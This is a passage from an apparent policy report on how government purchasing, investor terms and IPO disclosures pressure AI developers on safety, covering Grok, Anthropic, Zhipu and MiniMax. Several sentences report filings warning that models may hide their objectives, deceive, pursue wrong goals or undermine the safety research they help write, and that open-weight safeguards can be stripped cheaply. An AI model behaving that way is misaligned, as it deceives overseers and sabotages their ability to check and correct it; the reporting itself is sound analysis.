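Civilian agencies have also gone back to buying Claude on a larger scale. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA replaced an offer of $1 per user with a 40% discount on usage in October 2026. Anthropic is not known to have given up either of its two limits in return.

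### Federal purchases of Grok

The Pentagon announced xAI's contract in July 2025, less than a week after xAI released Grok 4 and before the company had published any model card. The Pentagon may have seen safety documents privately, but it evidently did not require xAI to publish any.

Objections delayed the civilian purchase. *Wired* reported that the General Services Administration (GSA) had planned to offer Grok alongside other chatbots in August 2025 but left it out after Grok's antisemitic posts. Later that month the White House told GSA to restore it "ASAP". In September GSA announced a deal that gave agencies 18 months of access to Grok for 42 cents per agency.

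Other objections had no visible effect. More than thirty advocacy groups asked OMB to stop agencies using Grok, and Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon about its contract. In January 2026, during the worldwide backlash over Grok's sexualised images, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put the model on its networks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability.

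OMB's rule came too late to explain xAI's first model card. Agencies ordering Grok since December 2025 have had to request a model card, but the rule covers purchases, not releases, so it did not stop xAI from launching Grok 4.5 without one in July 2026. Federal sales may have given xAI another reason to write its documents, but nobody has published evidence that xAI ran a particular test after a federal buyer asked for it.

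Microsoft was stricter than the Pentagon. It delayed Grok 4 and then sold it with a warning. The military had a larger budget and arguably more to lose from an unreliable model, but its leaders wanted to adopt AI quickly and with few restrictions.

### The proposal to bar Chinese models from federal work

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among twelve recommendations, none of which is law. Others would fund American open-weight models, require an inventory of the AI components in a product, and have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically.

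The chairmen were reacting to what American companies had bought. When it opened the inquiry in April, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited estimates that Chinese models had grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Airbnb's chief executive had said his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The inquiry also covered DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and inventory.

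The final report compares these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies kept buying after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models may be harder to remove because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

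The report gives two main security arguments, and a purchasing ban would help with only one. Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and keeping them out of federal systems would reduce that risk. The report also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars and use its hacking abilities. A ban would not prevent this, because attackers could still download the weights.

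A ban based on nationality would also give Chinese developers no reason to become safer. DeepSeek's new risk policy and outside test would not make it eligible to sell to the government, while an American developer with no framework still could. The chairmen could answer that the developer's government matters because a test cannot rule out hidden behaviour. That argument is reasonable for sensitive systems but weaker for routine work, where the government could ask every supplier for the same evidence.

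The first draft of GSA's clause allowed only American AI, but the final version lets contractors use fully open models, whose code and training data are public, without passing on the foreign-control rules to their developers. The exception does not cover models released with only their weights, as most Chinese models are. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, had objected that open-weight developers could not realistically accept duties from contractors they may never have dealt with.

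Cursor would be among the companies most affected by a ban, because it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. It would probably have to change the underlying model before the product could be used in federal contract work. The new supplier might have better safety documents, but only by accident, since the ban would not mention them.

### What corporate buyers demand

The committee found that the three companies in the House inquiry chose Chinese models for their price, performance and ease of customisation. It reviewed internal evaluation records, so some testing had taken place, but the companies went ahead with the purchases even though Alibaba and Moonshot are not known to have published safety frameworks. The three companies do not represent all buyers, because the inquiry picked them for using Chinese models.

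Standard questionnaires show more broadly what buyers ask. American universities use one called HECVAT to assess software suppliers, and its 2025 version added questions about AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published an AI questionnaire the same year, based on a list of 243 controls. Both concentrate on data protection, security and governance. Suppliers answer for themselves, and they can give good answers without testing whether their models could help someone make a weapon.

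Buyers can change a supplier's practice when many of them care about the same thing. Until March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on data that business customers sent through its API, unless they opted out. After developers criticized this, it stopped doing so by default. Customers could see a direct risk to their own secrets and could consider rival suppliers. They have less reason to pay for tests of biological risk, because a pandemic would harm everyone, not just the buyer.

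No supplier is known to have published a safety framework or tested for severe risks to win a corporate sale. Contracts are usually private, however, so a bank may have demanded such tests without outsiders knowing. The most visible response to customer demands is the certificates that agent companies have obtained, which mostly cover ordinary security.

Federal contracts could give private buyers better terms to copy. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing GSA's combination of notice before a model changes, access to its successor and tests run by the buyer. A hospital using an AI agent could then check whether the new model still followed the hospital's rules before losing access to the old one. Zava warns that private buyers should not assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and there is no evidence yet of how many have asked for these terms.

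## Investors: the 2023 venture capital pledge, contract terms and stock market disclosure

Investors can make their funding conditional on safety practices, as governments can with contracts. They have a reason to ask for safety tests, because an accident could destroy a company they part-own, but they earn most from companies that grow quickly. In November 2023, about 35 venture capital firms promised to promote responsible AI among the startups they fund. Stronger evidence has come from the stock market, where Zhipu, MiniMax and Anthropic all listed their shares in 2026 and had to tell buyers about their risks.

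### When an investor can act

Suppose a startup wants $50 million to build an agent that pays company bills. Before investing, a venture fund can ask for test results or hire someone to attack the product. It can also write conditions into the investment agreement or a side letter (a separate agreement with one investor). A covenant, a binding promise, might require the startup to test every major release and show the board the results. The fund could pay $25 million immediately and the rest once the agent passes an outside test. If the fund has a seat on the board, its director can keep asking about safety.

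A venture capital fund has the most power over a startup before it invests, though a popular startup can take money from a less demanding fund. After investing, the fund can sue over a broken covenant, but the lawsuit would hurt a company it partly owns.

When a company sells shares to the public, securities law requires it to disclose the main risks of its business, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. This makes listing documents more reliable than a voluntary pledge. However, a company can meet the requirement by describing a danger accurately, even if it does nothing to reduce it.

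### The venture capital pledge of November 2023

Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, wrote the "Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors". Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe founded the non-profit. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, joined the launch in San Francisco. She said commitments from the biggest AI companies were not enough, according to Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing*.

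The pledge has five parts, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development*, a law firm's summary, describes as follows:

- processes for governing AI development
- transparency about how the startup builds its systems
- forecasts of the technology's risks and benefits
- tests of product safety
- regular improvements

An accompanying protocol explains how to carry these out. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported that the protocol included testing tools and best practices, which a startup with no safety staff could use. But the five parts are so general that a startup could count almost any quality check as a safety test. A fund that backed an untested product would also break no contract.

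Reports differ on how many organisations signed. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reported nearly three dozen venture firms, while the non-profit's chairman counted more than 35 firms and at least 15 other companies. The investors included General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Insight Partners, Radical Ventures and SoftBank Investment Advisers, and the other companies included Inflection.

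Some investors outside the coalition criticised the pledge publicly. One objection to such pledges is that they ask small companies for work that only large ones can easily do. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the organising non-profit, acknowledged in Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) that early-stage companies lack the specialist safety teams that big companies have, but she saw this as a reason to give startups guidance.

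### Three developers with links to the pledge

Mistral is the most useful test of the pledge, because General Catalyst led its €600 million funding round in June 2024, seven months after signing. Mistral had just promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and General Catalyst could have made one a condition of the investment. Two years later, Mistral still had no public framework. General Catalyst may have checked the company's safety work privately, but its investment did not produce a framework that outsiders could use.

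Cohere, which Radical Ventures had backed since its early days, published a framework in February 2025. The Seoul deadline fell that month, which explains the timing better than the pledge Radical had signed fifteen months earlier. Inflection published no framework despite signing both the venture pledge and the Seoul commitments, but it had lost most of its staff by the time of the Seoul summit.

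These three cases concern model developers and public frameworks. The pledge mainly targeted smaller startups that build products. At those startups, a change might be as small as an extra round of testing before launch.

### Contract terms and Microsoft's investments

Investors and startups usually keep their agreements private, so a fund could require a startup to test for dangers without outsiders knowing. Published investment principles show only what a fund intends to do. For example, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* tells investors to consider the effects on free societies when they invest and to insist on "vigorous monitoring" for as long as they own the stake. These principles would bind a startup only if Paladin put them into a contract.

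Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came closer to a binding condition. The companies announced that a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, would commit them to secure and responsible AI development. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board. Ten months later, G42 published a safety framework that covered all nine elements METR looks for.

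Microsoft's investment in G42 is the most plausible case of an investor helping to spread a leader's practice to a follower. Microsoft had its own safety framework, a contract with G42 and a director on G42's board. But G42 had also signed the AI safety commitments in Seoul, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Neither company announced that the investment required a framework, so the deal may only have added to the other pressures.

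An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2025 mentioned safety more directly. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models developed after artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails. An independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, but this would only check what a model can do, and a dangerous model could pass.

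Large investors do not always have voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. They would have to influence its safety policy through their commercial contracts or by persuasion.

### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Models have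 also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that it might become less able to measure their alignment.

A week later, in an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In another amendment on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The voluntary safety policy had become relevant to securities law, because investors might sue if Anthropic had misled them about it.

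Critics thought the filing included too little about danger to people other than investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that companies like Anthropic should publish a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Both complaints stem partly from the filing's purpose, which is to tell investors how they might lose money. It would therefore treat a pandemic that began with a misused model as a risk of lawsuits, new laws or lost customers.

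The same rules make a company report its precautions as risks. Anthropic warned in its filing that its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases. A divided appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation in September, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. A follower reading the filing would learn that keeping a safety limit can be expensive.

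### What Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed in Hong Kong

Zhipu (Z.ai), listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax issued its prospectus on 31 December 2025 and expected to start trading on 9 January. Neither is known to have published the safety framework that the Seoul commitments require.

In its draft prospectus, MiniMax described alignment in terms a leading developer might use. It warned that advanced systems could develop unexpected abilities such as deception, and that competitive pressure could make the risks worse. But the consequences it listed were damage to its reputation, regulatory scrutiny and a loss of users' trust.

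| Subject | Anthropic | MiniMax (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm | Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity | Not in its list of AI's inherent risks |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, with possibly greater harm from biology | Fraud, deepfakes, misinformation, privacy violations and cyberattacks |
| Misaligned models | Could damage the company's own code and safety research | Could deceive or pursue the wrong goals |
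| Limits of safeguards | Alignment may become harder to measure | Filters may miss prohibited content |

MiniMax was most precise about copyright. Disney and other film studios had sued it over its video generator, and it calculated a worst case of $75 million, or $150,000 for each of about 500 works. It gave no such estimate for a safety failure. Its warning about its open-weight models covered competitors using its technology and disputes over licences, but not the risk that someone could remove a model's safeguards.

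The draft did disclose one product change. Apple removed an earlier version of MiniMax's Talkie app from its store in some countries for about two months from December 2024, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. Meanwhile, MiniMax adjusted the app, partly to improve its "risk management", and the updated version returned in February. Apple gave no reason, and MiniMax said that to its knowledge the cause was not a defect or anything illegal. Even so, a distributor's decision came before a safety-related change that users could see, and MiniMax had downloads to win back.

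Zhipu's prospectus gave more weight to state regulation. It highlighted the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. It also presented a low hallucination rate as a selling point, citing a leaderboard that ranked its GLM-4.5 model second in the world.

Listing then very probably led Zhipu to publish more. Knowledge Atlas Technology's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) came out in April, three months after its shares began trading, and includes an index to the Hong Kong exchange's reporting code. Its topics include technology ethics, information security, employee welfare and climate change. The exchange's code applies to companies in every industry and does not cover tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

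### Shareholders' demands and founders' control

Shareholders of a listed company can make management respond by proposing a resolution. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. The proposal lost but received 37.5% of the vote, a high share for a resolution that management opposed. Apple signed the White House commitments five months later but scored lowest of the signers at the end of that year, so neither the vote nor the signature had produced much public evidence of safety work.

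Anthropic's shareholders have less power than Apple's. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

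This structure protects the company from shareholders who want it to release models faster, and would equally protect it from any who wanted more testing than the founders did. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a specialist in AI safety.

### Growth against liability and reputation

Wagner and her colleague Gaurab Bansal argued in 2023 that investors and customers would avoid startups that could not guarantee responsible use of AI. Santa Clara University's *Responsible AI Venture Council* similarly argues that ethical guidelines help venture funds prepare for regulation and attract investors of their own. Lawsuits lend the argument some support. MiniMax told investors that other companies had faced claims over chatbots and users' suicides, and that even an unsuccessful case could be costly.

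The argument weakens when the possible damage exceeds the value of the company. Suppose $2 million of testing would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The public would gain $10 million in expected savings, five times the cost of the testing. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their benefit depends on the company's value.

| Value of the company | Shareholders' expected saving | Result after paying for tests |
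|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $200,000 | Loss of $1.8 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | No gain or loss |
| $2 billion | $10 million | Gain of $8 million |

Investors who care only about returns would therefore press large companies to test and let small ones skip testing, even though an accident at either would be equally bad. Venture funds have another reason to tolerate risk, because they spread their money across many startups and expect a few successes to cover the losses from the rest.

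The listing documents show pressure to grow. MiniMax spent $180.3 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue. Stockopedia described both Chinese companies as losing money in price wars and going public unusually early. A company in that position has a strong reason to release its next model on time.

Anthropic is far richer but has much larger spending commitments. By November 2026 it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its cash of around $131 billion would help it survive a delay, but it would still have to pay its bills while a model was on hold.

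In June, days after it filed confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He also thinks Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors it needs the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a warning.

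Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers may have judged the company's precautions adequate, or they may have expected that a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.
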